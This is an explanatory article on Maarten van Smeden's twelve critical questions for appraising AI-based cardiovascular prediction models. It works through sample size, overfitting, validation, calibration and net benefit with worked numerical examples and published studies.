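# Maarten van Smeden's critical questions for AI prediction models in cardiology

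## Van Smeden, the 2022 article and the terms it uses

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a person's probability of having a condition now, or of developing one within a set period. The Framingham risk score, one of many such models in cardiology, estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from facts such as age and blood pressure. Doctors use such scores when deciding whom to treat. Researchers now also build prediction models with artificial intelligence (AI). Some detect irregular heart rhythms from electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and others look for early signs of a narrowed aortic valve.

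In 2022 the medical statistician Maarten van Smeden and ten co-authors published *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence-based prediction models for cardiovascular disease* in the *European Heart Journal*. The article proposes twelve questions to help medical professionals tell the AI models that can add value to patient care from those that cannot (Van Smeden, Heinze et al., 2022).

Van Smeden holds master's degrees in statistics and epidemiology and finished a PhD in medical statistics and epidemiology in 2016, according to Utrecht University's *Maarten van Smeden*. From 2017 to 2020 he worked at Leiden University Medical Center on statistical methods for routine healthcare data. UMC Utrecht's profile *Maarten van Smeden* lists him in 2026 as associate professor of epidemiologic methods and head of the methodology research programme at the Julius Center, the university hospital's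 centre for health sciences and primary care. He and Olaf Cremer, a professor of intensive care, direct the hospital's lab for AI methods. The lab studies statistical, ethical and legal questions about medical AI and advises the people who develop and use it, according to UMC Utrecht's *AI Methods Lab*.

### The article and its twelve questions

The journal received the manuscript in November 2021, accepted a revised version the following April and put it online on 26 May 2022 as a "state of the art review". Four of the eleven authors work in cardiology departments. Most of the others work in biostatistics, epidemiology or health informatics. They ran no experiment and tested no model of their own; they explain each question briefly and illustrate it with earlier studies. In shortened form, van Smeden and colleagues ask:

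1. Does the medical problem need AI?
2. Where does the model fit in the clinical workflow?
3. Do the data represent the patients who will receive the predictions?
4. Is the moment of prediction clear, and is every input available by then?
5. Did the researchers establish the outcome reliably and independently?
6. Was the sample large enough?
7. Did the testing avoid an over-optimistic estimate of performance?
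8. Did the evaluation go beyond simple classification statistics?
9. Did the researchers follow reporting guidelines?
10. Did they consider fairness between groups of patients?
11. Is the model open to testing, updating and use by others?
12. Do the researchers avoid reading too much into the links between inputs and outcome?

The list has no scoring system or pass mark, so the reader has to weigh the answers. Sometimes one answer is enough to rule out a model. For example, a model that needs information from after an operation cannot make a prediction before it, however well it does on the other eleven questions. Van Smeden and colleagues add that many of the questions may also apply to models without AI.

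### The basic terms, through one example

Suppose researchers build a model to estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The model is *prognostic* because it predicts a future event, whereas a *diagnostic* model estimates whether a person has a condition now. The heart attack or stroke is the *outcome*, and the ten years are the *prediction horizon*. The model's inputs, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, are its *predictors*, which machine-learning papers call *features*. A predictor can be a single number, but some models use a whole ECG, a scan or the free text of a patient's record.

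A *regression model* combines weighted predictors in an equation. Logistic regression, a common form for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up a score and converts it into a probability. With invented weights, the equation might be:

score = −9 + 0.07 × age + 0.016 × systolic blood pressure + 0.7 if the person smokes

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A 60-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 150 has a score of −1.7, which gives a ten-year risk of about 15%. A non-smoker with the same age and blood pressure has a score of −2.4 and a risk of about 8%. Cox regression, another traditional method, can also use data from people who left the study before the ten years ended.

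*Machine learning* here means more flexible methods outside traditional regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums. These methods can detect, for example, that high blood pressure matters more at 50 than at 80, whereas in a standard regression a researcher has to write that pattern into the equation. Medical papers often call these methods AI, but the boundary of the term is vague. In their glossary, van Smeden and colleagues define an AI prediction model as one developed "using AI methodology". To find out whether the extra flexibility helps, researchers compare the new model with a *baseline model*, the existing or simpler alternative. In this example, the Framingham score would be a natural choice.

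A flexible model can also learn chance patterns that will not recur in new patients, which is called *overfitting*. If the researchers have data on only 400 people, 40 of whom had a heart attack or stroke, the model may learn that people with a blood pressure between 137 and 139 are unusually safe because nobody in that range happened to have an event.

*Discrimination* is one aspect of performance. It is how well the model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. For example, two people who had an event might have predicted risks of 20% and 8%, and three who did not might have predicted risks of 12%, 5% and 3%. Pairing each person who had an event with each person who did not gives six pairs. The person with the event has the higher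 predicted risk in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Many papers report a C index, which equals the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome.

If the model halved all five risks, their order and the AUROC would stay the same, but each patient would be given a risk half as large. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 100 should have an event. If only 50 do, the predicted risk is twice the actual risk, and a doctor who starts treatment at 10% will treat people whose actual risk is 5%. On the social network Bluesky, van Smeden has complained that people overlook the difference between AUROC and calibration, and that the model with the best AUROC does not always make the best predictions.

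*Internal validation* means testing a model with the development data only. The simplest method is to set aside a random portion of the patients once for testing. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into, for example, ten parts, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. In bootstrapping, they rebuild the model on many random resamples of the data and measure how much its performance drops outside each resample. *External validation* uses data from another period, place or population. For example, researchers could test a ten-year risk model from Dutch hospitals on patients in Greek hospitals.

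None of these measures shows whether using the model would do more good than harm. *Net benefit* is an attempt to put that on a scale. It counts true positives (people the model flags who do have the outcome), subtracts false positives after weighting them for harm, and divides by the number of patients:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Here t is the risk threshold at which doctors would treat. Choosing a threshold of 10% implies that missing one event is as bad as treating nine people unnecessarily, so each false positive counts for one ninth. If the model flags 200 of 1,000 people, and 60 of those flagged would have had an event, the net benefit is (60 − 140/9) / 1,000, or about 0.044. This is equivalent to finding about 44 true positives per 1,000 patients with no false positives.

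*Risk of bias* is the chance that flaws in a study's design or analysis make the reported performance systematically wrong. A model from a study at high risk of bias may still be good, but the published results are weak evidence that it is.

### The covid-19 review

Van Smeden had seen many such flaws before he wrote for cardiologists. During the pandemic he and Laure Wynants of Maastricht University led an international team that appraised prediction models for covid-19. The team published the results in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a living review, which they update as new studies appear. The first version covered 31 models, and in the preprint the team rated all of them at high risk of bias and recommended none for use in practice.

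For the fourth and last update, which the *BMJ* accepted in July 2022, the team screened 126,978 titles and included 412 studies, which described 731 new models or validations. At least two reviewers independently extracted the data from each study, and the team judged risk of bias with PROBAST, a standard tool that covers a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. Because tests for the virus had become widely available, Wynants and colleagues left out the diagnostic models and concentrated on 606 prognostic entries, 381 of them new models and 225 external validations of existing ones.

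They rated 545 of the 606, or 90%, at high risk of bias. The risk was unclear for 32 and low for 29. The most common fault was too small a sample, in 67% of cases. The median development study had 414 patients, 74 of whom had the outcome. In 56%, the researchers had evaluated performance incompletely or with unsuitable statistics, and only 26% came with a calibration plot, a graph of predicted against observed risks. Developers of 262 of the 381 new models did not publish the underlying equation, so others could not check or adjust it from the paper alone. A quarter of all entries had low risk of bias in everything but the analysis, so better statistics could have avoided the problem.

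The twelve questions cover many of the same faults, and van Smeden, Heinze, Van Calster and Moons worked on both the article and the review. The 90% figure does not transfer directly to AI in cardiology, because the reviewers included any model or scoring system with several predictors, whatever its method. They also acknowledged that the early studies were done under severe time pressure, whereas cardiologists have had decades to collect data. The review is better evidence that weak prediction models get through peer review than it is evidence about machine learning itself.

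### Van Smeden's view of AI

In lecture slides from 2021 and 2023, van Smeden called himself sceptical of the hype around AI, but he also listed real advances, including trials that show benefit. He wrote in the slides that machine learning "refers to a culture, not to methods". He repeated this point on Bluesky, writing that data analysis "cannot be meaningfully categorised" into machine learning and statistics. He describes them as two cultures that share much of their history, many of their goals and methods such as logistic regression.

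If he is right, a model's label reveals little about its quality, and readers should ask the same questions about a neural network as about a logistic regression. The label does carry some information, since Van Smeden and colleagues point out that more complex models usually need much larger samples, and that random forests and neural networks lack the readable weights of a regression equation. They call AI's potential to improve predictions "beyond dispute" when developers train it in the right way on the right data, but say that a gain over existing models is not guaranteed.

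He has recently worked on explainable AI, methods meant to show how a model arrives at its predictions. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025), with van Smeden as last author, examines whether these methods serve to explain, predict or describe. Van Smeden (2025) announced the preprint on Bluesky on 11 August. He summarised that the methods often explain poorly but can be very useful for description, and that clinicians should be very careful about using them in decisions.

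*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (van Royen, Weerts and colleagues, 2026), again with van Smeden as last author, argues that trust in a model should come from rigorous validation and from studies of its effect on medical decisions, and that doctors and patients should not expect explanations to create it. This is a change of emphasis from 2022, when van Smeden and his co-authors suggested that showing which predictors contribute most might help to overcome users' distrust of complex models.

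Van Smeden has also helped document a limitation of validation. UMC Utrecht lists among his publications a January 2026 paper by Yusufujiang and colleagues on deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a deep vein. They found that AI models with similar overall performance could give widely different predictions for the same person. A hospital's choice between two models that look equally good in validation could therefore change what it tells some patients about their risk.

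## Is the model needed, and do its data fit the patients?

### Question 1: does the problem need a new model?

Van Smeden and colleagues report that more than 360 models already existed for predicting cardiovascular disease in the general population, along with over 160 specifically for women and over 80 for sudden cardiac arrest. They note that doctors use few of these models. The figure of 360 comes from a review by Damen, Hooft and colleagues, *Systematic review of prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk*, which they presented at a 2016 conference with the subtitle "stop developing, start validating". *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* (2024) reviewed the literature up to July 2021 and identified 486 AI models in 79 articles. No independent team had externally validated any of the models.

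A reader should therefore look for a medical problem that existing models handle badly, and then for a fair comparison with the best of those models. The new model has an advantage because its weights come from the study's own data, whereas an older score's weights come from another population. Researchers can remove this advantage by re-estimating the older score's weights on the same data. *Circulating inflammation-related proteome improves cardiovascular risk prediction*, for example, did this with SCORE2, a European ten-year risk score, before testing whether blood proteins improved on it.

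In the January 2025 study *A novel machine learning-based cancer-specific cardiovascular disease risk score*, the new score had an AUROC of 0.84 among patients with breast cancer, against 0.68 to 0.76 for scores made for the general population. One of those general scores predicted a ten-year risk of 10.2% when the actual risk was 21.3%. The new score's advantage may come as much from being built on cancer patients as from its algorithm. Comparing it with a Cox regression built on the same patients would separate the two effects.

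Both models also need the same predictors. If a neural network receives a hundred laboratory results and the regression only age and blood pressure, the comparison is mostly between two sets of data. Finally, both need equally careful tuning, which means choosing a method's settings, such as the number of trees in a random forest. Regression also involves choices, such as whether the effect of age may follow a curve and how strongly to shrink the weights to limit overfitting. Trying 200 versions of a random forest but only one straight-line regression gives the forest an unfair advantage.

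In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) examined how machine learning compares with logistic regression when the comparison is fair. They collected 71 studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that had built clinical prediction models with both methods. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 candidate predictors. They extracted 282 comparisons of AUROC from 58 of the papers. They rated a comparison at low risk of bias only if the validation was sound and the study's researchers had treated both methods alike in which predictors they considered, how they selected among them, how they handled continuous predictors such as age, and whether they corrected for rare outcomes.

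In the 145 comparisons that passed, the average difference between the methods was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better by an average of 0.34 on the logarithmic scale that Christodoulou and colleagues used, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)). For a regression with an AUROC of 0.75, that would mean an AUROC of about 0.81 for machine learning. The confidence interval for the 145 comparisons ran from −0.18 to 0.18, which would put machine learning between about 0.71 and 0.78 against the same regression, so a modest average advantage for either method remains possible.

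This pattern would be expected if careless comparisons create much of machine learning's apparent advantage, but the careful and careless studies may also have differed in their diseases or sample sizes, so it isn't proof. The review is also dated as evidence about current AI. The most common machine-learning method was the single decision tree, which was also the weakest, and 22 of the 26 studies with neural networks used only one hidden layer. All 23 comparisons with more than 100 predictors were at high risk of bias, so the review cannot show whether machine learning helps when there are very many predictors. But the regressions were seldom at their best, since only seven studies investigated whether a predictor's effect followed a curve.

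### The coronary mortality study

In his lectures van Smeden has used a 2018 study as an example of hype. Steele, Denaxas and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning models in electronic health records can outperform conventional survival models*, predicted death from any cause in 82,197 people in England with coronary artery disease. (Spiros Denaxas later co-wrote the article with the twelve questions.) They built the models on two thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest, with these results:

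| Model | Predictors | C index |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 1 | 0.74 |
| Cox regression | 27, chosen by experts | 0.793 |
| Random survival forest | 98, chosen from 586 by a statistical test | 0.797 |
| Elastic net Cox regression | 586 | 0.801 |

The best model beat the conventional one by 0.008, which means it would rank about eight more pairs of patients correctly out of every 1,000. With so many patients, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the 0.053 that the experts' predictors added to age alone.

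The winning model used an elastic net, a penalty that shrinks the weights in the equation and sets many of them to zero. Christodoulou and colleagues count such penalised models as regression, so by their definition the study compared a regression on 27 predictors with a regression on 586. Steele and colleagues write that random forests "did not outperform Cox models", and the forests were also clearly worse calibrated.

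Their conclusion, that the model had "comparable or better performance", is milder than their title. Part of their case was that the winning model saved labour, since it needed no experts to pick predictors and no one to fill in missing values. It also picked up predictors that a cardiologist might not think of, such as laxative prescriptions and home visits, which are probably signs of frailty. The conventional model may have had an unfair advantage of its own. The researchers filled gaps in its data using later measurements and whether the patient had died, and they found some evidence that this leaked information into the test. The true gain could therefore be somewhat larger than 0.008.

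The press coverage went much further. ITPro's *An AI is better at diagnosing heart disease than a doctor* claimed that the AI was more accurate than trained doctors, but Steele and colleagues had tested no doctors, and everyone in their study had already been diagnosed with heart disease.

### Where machine learning has done better

More recently, machine learning has outperformed regression in some direct comparisons on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. In a July 2026 study, *Quantifying the Predictive Power of Social Determinants of Health in Cardiovascular Disease*, a boosting method called XGBoost predicted ten-year cardiovascular disease with an AUROC of 0.727. On the same test patients, Cox regression reached 0.718 and SCORE2 0.697. XGBoost's gain over Cox regression was statistically significant but only 0.009. The Cox model improved on SCORE2 by 0.021, more than twice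 as much, without machine learning. A random forest did worse than the Cox model, at 0.709.

In *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction*, Liu, Krentz and colleagues (2026) used the records of 469,496 patients of English general practices. They gave every method the predictors of QRISK3, the British risk score, and also included QRISK3's interactions between predictors in the Cox baseline. Random survival forests did best, with an AUROC of 0.738 for men and 0.778 for women, and outperformed Cox regression in both discrimination and calibration.

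This is a fairer design than most, and the researchers also held back all London practices for a separate test. But one person could contribute several overlapping ten-year records. Unless the researchers kept each person's records together when they randomly split the remaining data, some people appeared in both the training and the test set, which tends to favour flexible methods. This is less of a problem in the London test.

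Larger gains deserve more suspicion. *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* (Yu, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies of patients who had a blocked artery reopened after a heart attack. The average AUROC was 0.88 for machine learning and 0.79 for conventional scores. However, the review used the best machine-learning model from each study. It also counted logistic regression as machine learning, and one study used no other machine-learning method. Only two studies included external validation, and only two checked calibration. The highest AUROC, 0.99, came from a single hospital with 656 patients. The pooled result is decent evidence that a new model can beat an old score in the hospital where researchers built it, but little evidence that the new model has to be AI.

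*Biomarker panels for improved risk prediction and enhanced biological insights*, a July 2025 study of atrial fibrillation, reported an AUROC of 0.95 for XGBoost on a combined outcome and 0.74 for both Cox regression and a random forest. Like XGBoost, a random forest can detect curved relationships and interactions, so it is hard to see what XGBoost could have found that the forest missed. Before believing such a gap, a reader should check whether the researchers tested XGBoost on patients it had learned from.

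Christodoulou and colleagues' result does not apply to models that learn directly from ECGs or images, because they left such models out. A ten-second ECG with 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second, consists of 60,000 numbers. The 300th number has no fixed meaning, because it may fall on a heartbeat in one patient and between beats in another. A regression cannot use the trace until someone has reduced it to measurements such as heart rate, and that step may discard useful information. A neural network can learn from the trace itself.

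Question 1 still applies. In Imperial College London's *AI model can predict health risks, including early death, from ECGs*, the senior researcher, Fu Siong Ng, calls his team's model "credible and reliable" and suggests that the NHS could use it in future. A useful baseline for a model like this would be a regression on age, sex and the measurements cardiologists already take from an ECG. If the network does no better than the regression, using the raw trace has added nothing. For a diagnostic model, the natural comparison may be with a doctor or an existing test. Impressive figures prove little without a comparison, especially in small studies. The 2025 review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction* lists a study on leaking heart valves with a sensitivity and specificity above 99%, based on ultrasound images from 102 patients.

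### Question 2: where does the model fit in the clinical workflow?

A prediction helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Researchers should state who will use the model, for which patients and at what point in their care, and whether it will replace an existing test or add to it. QRISK3 has a clear place in care. As Liu and colleagues describe, British GPs invite people aged 40 and over for a cardiovascular check every five years, and the national guideline uses a ten-year risk of 10% as the threshold for recommending statins. A new model that uses the same records could replace QRISK3, but one that needs an MRI scan of the heart could not, because GPs will not order a scan for every healthy 40-year-old.

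When developers neglect this question, they may discover the problem only once the model is in the clinic. Van Smeden and colleagues give two examples. An AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, required staff to upload images of patients' eyes, and the extra work was an important barrier to using it. Doctors with access to a model for nausea after surgery did not find its predictions useful for deciding on treatment. Other models fail because the hospital's computers cannot run them or because staff do not trust them. Van Smeden and colleagues suggest looking for such barriers during development, when developers can still choose a simpler model. Few studies examine these barriers, so a reader usually has to judge them from the paper's description of the intended use.

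### Question 3: do the data represent the patients?

The retinopathy system also had a problem with its data. In eye clinics in Thailand, its algorithm was unchanged, but it performed poorly when bad lighting affected the images.

The same can happen with a simple measurement such as blood pressure. Suppose researchers build a model using the average of three readings by a trained nurse. In a busy clinic, where a doctor takes one hurried reading, the measurement will contain more error and the model will do worse. The data used to develop a model should therefore resemble the data its users will have, even when cleaner data are available, and a paper should describe how the researchers obtained their measurements.

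The mix of patients matters even more in testing than in development. For example, a model that detects a narrowed aortic valve might have an AUROC of 0.95 when separating severe cases from people with healthy valves, but 0.70 for mild cases. If 80% of the cases in the test are severe, the overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. In a general practice where only 20% of cases are severe, it is 0.75, so a reader who sees only the 0.90 will expect too much. Adding healthy volunteers who would never have come for the test can also inflate the result. If the outcome is more or less common in the study than in the clinic, the predicted risks may also be miscalibrated.

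Leaving out patients with incomplete data is a less obvious way to distort the patient mix. In the coronary mortality study, 64% of patients had no recorded total cholesterol and 92% had no recorded heart rate. Those without a cholesterol value had worse survival. If Steele and colleagues had kept only complete records, they would have been left with an unusual minority of their patients.

A reader can't check any of this without knowing where the data came from. Steele and colleagues name their four sources, which include 244 general practices and the national death register, and state how patients entered the study. If the data are instead a spreadsheet from a public website with no named hospital, dates or entry criteria, a reader can't tell which patients they represent, or whether the patients are real. Even well-documented data may come from a region unlike the reader's own. Of the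 114 datasets behind the 486 AI models in the 2024 review, 67 came from Europe and North America and none from Africa.

### Question 4: was every predictor available at the moment of prediction?

To check this, a reader can ask whether a doctor would know each predictor at the moment of prediction. Van Smeden and colleagues describe a model that fails this test. Its developers wanted to predict, before the operation, which patients would die in hospital after transcatheter aortic valve replacement, in which doctors insert a new heart valve through a blood vessel. But the predictors included kidney injury, sepsis and cardiac arrest that occurred after the operation.

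These complications are unknown before the operation, and they also make the model look better than it is, because a patient whose heart has stopped is more likely to die. The developers could drop these predictors and test the model again, or have it predict at a fixed time after the operation. If they chose the later prediction, they would have to test the model on patients still alive at that time, using only the complications that had already happened. The model could then no longer help anyone decide whether to operate.

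Sometimes the problem is in the data preparation, where it is easier to miss. Liu and colleagues accepted a smoking status recorded up to six months after a patient's year of entry, and estimated some missing blood pressures and cholesterol values from readings within two years before or after that window. A GP calculating a patient's risk today would not have such later data. Every method in the study used the same data, so this may not affect which performs best, but all of them could perform somewhat worse in real use.

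A prognostic model also needs a stated prediction horizon and a way to handle censoring, which happens when a person's records stop before the horizon ends. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of a heart attack over ten years, spread evenly over time, and 400 of them move away after five years. The researchers will see 60 heart attacks among the 600 who stay and 20 among the 400 who leave. If they count everyone else as free of heart attacks, they will estimate the risk at 8% instead of 10%.

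Some models assume that people with censored records stayed healthy, a mistake common enough to matter. Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* reports that researchers writing in the *BMJ* compared 19 methods, 12 of them machine learning, and saw the worst results when a model made this assumption. The researchers recommend survival models, such as Cox regression, instead.

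### Question 5: did the researchers establish the outcome reliably and independently?

A model learns to predict whatever the researchers recorded as the outcome, including their mistakes. Some conditions have no perfect test, such as heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood with each beat. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and the reference test misses 30 of them and wrongly diagnoses 45 of the others. A perfect model would then appear to miss 45 of the 115 patients who tested positive, and 30 of its 100 correct diagnoses would count as false alarms, so it would score lower than a model that copied the test's errors.

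Researchers can reduce such errors by having experts judge each case. Van Smeden and colleagues want researchers to report how many experts assessed each patient, how experienced they were, what information and how much time they had, and how they settled disagreements. Without these details, another team cannot repeat the labelling or judge how far to trust it.

The experts who judge the outcome should usually not know the predictors. If a cardiologist knows that a patient smokes and has high blood pressure, they may be more likely to diagnose ambiguous chest pain as a heart attack. The model will then find a strong link between smoking and heart attacks, but part of that link will come only from the cardiologist's judgement. Death from any cause is largely unaffected by this problem, which is one strength of the coronary mortality study, but cause of death can be affected because someone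 has to decide it.

Routine records bring a further problem, since a missing diagnosis can mean either that nothing happened or that no one recorded it. Liu and colleagues took their outcomes from GP records and assumed that patients with no recorded cardiovascular disease had none. The established scores have similar flaws. An April 2026 appraisal, *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models*, rated QRISK3, SCORE2 and the American PREVENT score each at high risk of bias in at least one domain. SCORE2 is meant to predict both fatal and non-fatal events, but 12 of the 45 cohorts used to develop it had not recorded the non-fatal ones, so people in those cohorts who survived a heart attack were counted as never having had one.

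## Are the reported results reliable and clinically useful?

### Question 6: was the sample large enough?

A dataset can come from the right patients but include too few of them. Van Smeden and colleagues name three things that increase the number of patients a developer needs: an outcome whose frequency is far from 50%, predictors only weakly related to the outcome, and a model with many predictors or a complex form.

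Researchers have long used a rule of thumb of ten events per predictor. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), with van Smeden as last author, argued in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that this is too simple. They proposed several calculations, the largest of which sets the minimum. One of them limits overfitting:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of people and p is the number of parameters, which are the weights the researchers consider, including any they later drop. A predictor with three categories takes two parameters, and a curved effect of age takes at least two. S is the expected shrinkage. An S of 0.9 means the weights would have to shrink by 10% to suit new patients. R² (the Cox-Snell version) measures how much of the variation in the outcome the model explains.

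Suppose researchers consider 20 parameters for an outcome that affects 5% of people, and expect an R² of 0.05. The highest possible R² for an outcome this rare is 0.33, so 0.05 is less poor than it sounds. With S at 0.9, the formula gives 20 / (−0.1 × −0.0572), or about 3,500 people, 175 of whom would have the outcome.

Doubling the number of parameters doubles the required sample size. Halving R² also roughly doubles it, to 7,100. Rarer outcomes require larger samples too. If R² is held at 15% of its maximum, the usual fallback when there is no earlier model, the formula requires about 1,500 people for an outcome that affects half of them and 10,800 for one that affects 1%.

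In the 5% example, the old rule would have required 200 events, slightly more than necessary. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model with 20 parameters, an R² of 0.1 and an outcome that occurs in 30% of people requires a sample of 1,698 people, or about 25 events per parameter. The old rule would have allowed a study less than half that size.

The formula covers only one criterion, depends on a guess about R², and applies to regression. In 2022 van Smeden and colleagues found no formal rule for random forests or neural networks and suggested a learning curve instead. To draw one, researchers train the model on, for example, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 patients and plot its performance on other patients each time. If the curve is still rising at the end, the model needs more data, but researchers find this out only after collecting the data.

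Newer methods use simulation to check in advance whether a development sample is large enough. In *A general sample size framework*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025) start from an assumed true model and a realistic set of patients. They draw thousands of development samples of a given size, apply the planned modelling method to each, and measure how far the resulting models fall short of the true one. This works for any modelling method, and researchers can require more than good average performance, such as a 90% chance that the model's AUROC is less than 0.025 below the true model's.

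*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) presents pmsims, a free program that combines simulation with learning curves to look for the smallest sample at which at least 80% of the simulated models reach the target. The paper also compares existing methods on three cases. Machine learning needed five to ten times as much data as regression on average, but the estimates varied widely between methods, from 200 to 6,000 people for logistic regression in one case. Two sound calculations can differ many times over, so a reader should check what target a sample-size calculation used.

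Until there is an agreed rule for machine learning, the minimum sample size for regression can serve as a lower bound. *Larger sample sizes are needed when developing a clinical prediction model* (Tsegaye, Snell and colleagues, 2025) applied this minimum to 36 machine-learning studies of cancer from December 2022. Only one study had justified its sample size. Seventeen reported enough information to calculate the minimum, and five of these met it. The median shortfall was 302 patients with the outcome.

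Sample sizes may be somewhat better in cardiology. The 486 cardiovascular AI models reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* had medians of 4,466 people, 504 events and 21 predictors. A study of that size would meet the criterion for regression in the 5% example, but would be much too small if machine learning needs five times as much data.

A large training sample does not make an individual's predicted risk precise, because it reduces only the uncertainty that comes from which patients are in the sample. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer for each of three sample sizes and applied them to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 22 percentage points on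 average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. When the modelling choices, the measurements and the hospital varied too, that range was still 39 points with 10,000 patients. The larger training sets were synthetic, and the range would be narrower for a rarer outcome.

The test data must also be large enough. Sample-size formulas for testing a model apply however it was developed, so AI developers have no good reason to skip them. Van Smeden and colleagues write that testing usually requires several hundred people. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) warn that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers.

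### Question 7: did the testing avoid optimism?

An overfitted model performs better on its development data than it will on new patients, because it has learned chance patterns that new patients won't share. Cross-validation and bootstrapping can estimate the size of this optimism, but only if the researchers repeat every modelling step in each round. Suppose they measure 5,000 blood proteins, none of which is related to heart failure. At a significance level of 1%, about 50 will seem related by chance. If the researchers pick those 50 using all the patients and cross-validate only the final model, the patients in each test part have already influenced the choice of predictors. The AUROC will be well above 0.5, although the model predicts no better than chance. If they instead choose the proteins afresh in each round, using only the patients outside the test part, the AUROC will be about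 0.5. They also need to repeat any tuning, and any selection of the best of several models, in each round.

Many AI papers randomly split one dataset into training and test sets, and readers often mistake this for external validation. Both sets come from the same hospitals and years, with the same equipment and recording habits, so the test cannot show whether the model works elsewhere. A single split also wastes data. With 1,000 patients, 100 events and 30% set aside, the developers lose 300 patients for training and test the model on only about 30 events.

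External validation can be narrow or broad. In a narrow example from Van Smeden and colleagues, researchers updated models that predict early death after aortic valve implantation, using data from 13 Dutch heart centres from 2013 to 2016, then tested them on patients from the same centres in 2017. A broad validation, by other researchers in another region, is a harder test, and a widely used commercial sepsis model did very poorly in one.

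No independent team had tested any of the 486 cardiovascular AI models in the 2024 review. The reviewers counted 106 external validations, but the developers had done all of them and published them in the same article as the model. About two thirds of the validation datasets came from the same country as the development data. The reviewers rated all the models at high risk of bias. Their search ended in July 2021, so it missed recent models, but Yu and colleagues' smaller, newer count is hardly better, at two out of ten studies.

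Even a good external validation leaves more uncertainty than its confidence intervals suggest. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 1,231 patients from one region and tested it on 1,717 from another. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, was 1.13, with a conventional 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.34. That interval treats the model as fixed. It widened to 0.67–1.58 when they allowed for the different model that another development sample would have produced. The AUROC's interval widened less, from 0.73–0.83 to 0.72–0.84, so a validation can be fairly conclusive about how well a model ranks patients by risk but leave its calibration uncertain.

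### Can a model ever be validated?

Van Smeden and colleagues write that an AI prediction model is "never truly validated". Patients, measurements and treatments differ between hospitals and change over time, so they regard an external validation as a snapshot. It can show how much performance varies and whether the model needs updating, but it cannot prove that the model will work everywhere.

A more radical proposal is to replace external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test at regular intervals. This would show a hospital in Rotterdam how well the model works there this year, whereas good results from Boston in 2019 are only weak evidence of that. Regular testing would also reveal if the model is getting worse.

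The main obstacle to local testing is collecting enough events. Older guidance asks for at least 100 to 200 in a validation study. A hospital with 1,000 eligible patients a year, 5% of whom have the outcome, would need two to four years to reach that number. For ten-year risks, it would have to rely on old records. Using the model also affects the test, because if doctors successfully treat the patients it flags, fewer of them will have events and a well-calibrated model will seem to overestimate risk. External validation also lets others expose a bad model before any hospital pays to install it. Local testing is therefore better as an addition to external validation than as a replacement for it.

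### Question 8: did the evaluation go beyond simple classification statistics?

Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have a dangerous heart rhythm. A model that classifies everyone as healthy is right about 9,900 of them, so its accuracy is 99%, but it finds none of the cases. A second model flags 500 people and finds 80 of the 100 cases, but its accuracy is only 95.6% because it also raises 420 false alarms. Someone choosing by accuracy would therefore pick the first model, even though it is useless.

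Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), including van Smeden, assessed 32 performance measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They call a measure *proper* if incorrect probabilities cannot, on average, score better than the correct ones. Accuracy is improper at most thresholds that doctors would use, and so is the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patients who have the outcome with the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags.

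They used ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to demonstrate the problem. Among 894 women, its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. When they recalibrated the model to correct this, its accuracy and F1 score got worse.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation report the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of thresholds (a *decision curve*), and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the outcome. Cardiology studies have often reported only the AUROC. The review of 486 models found a C index for 482 and a calibration plot for 90.

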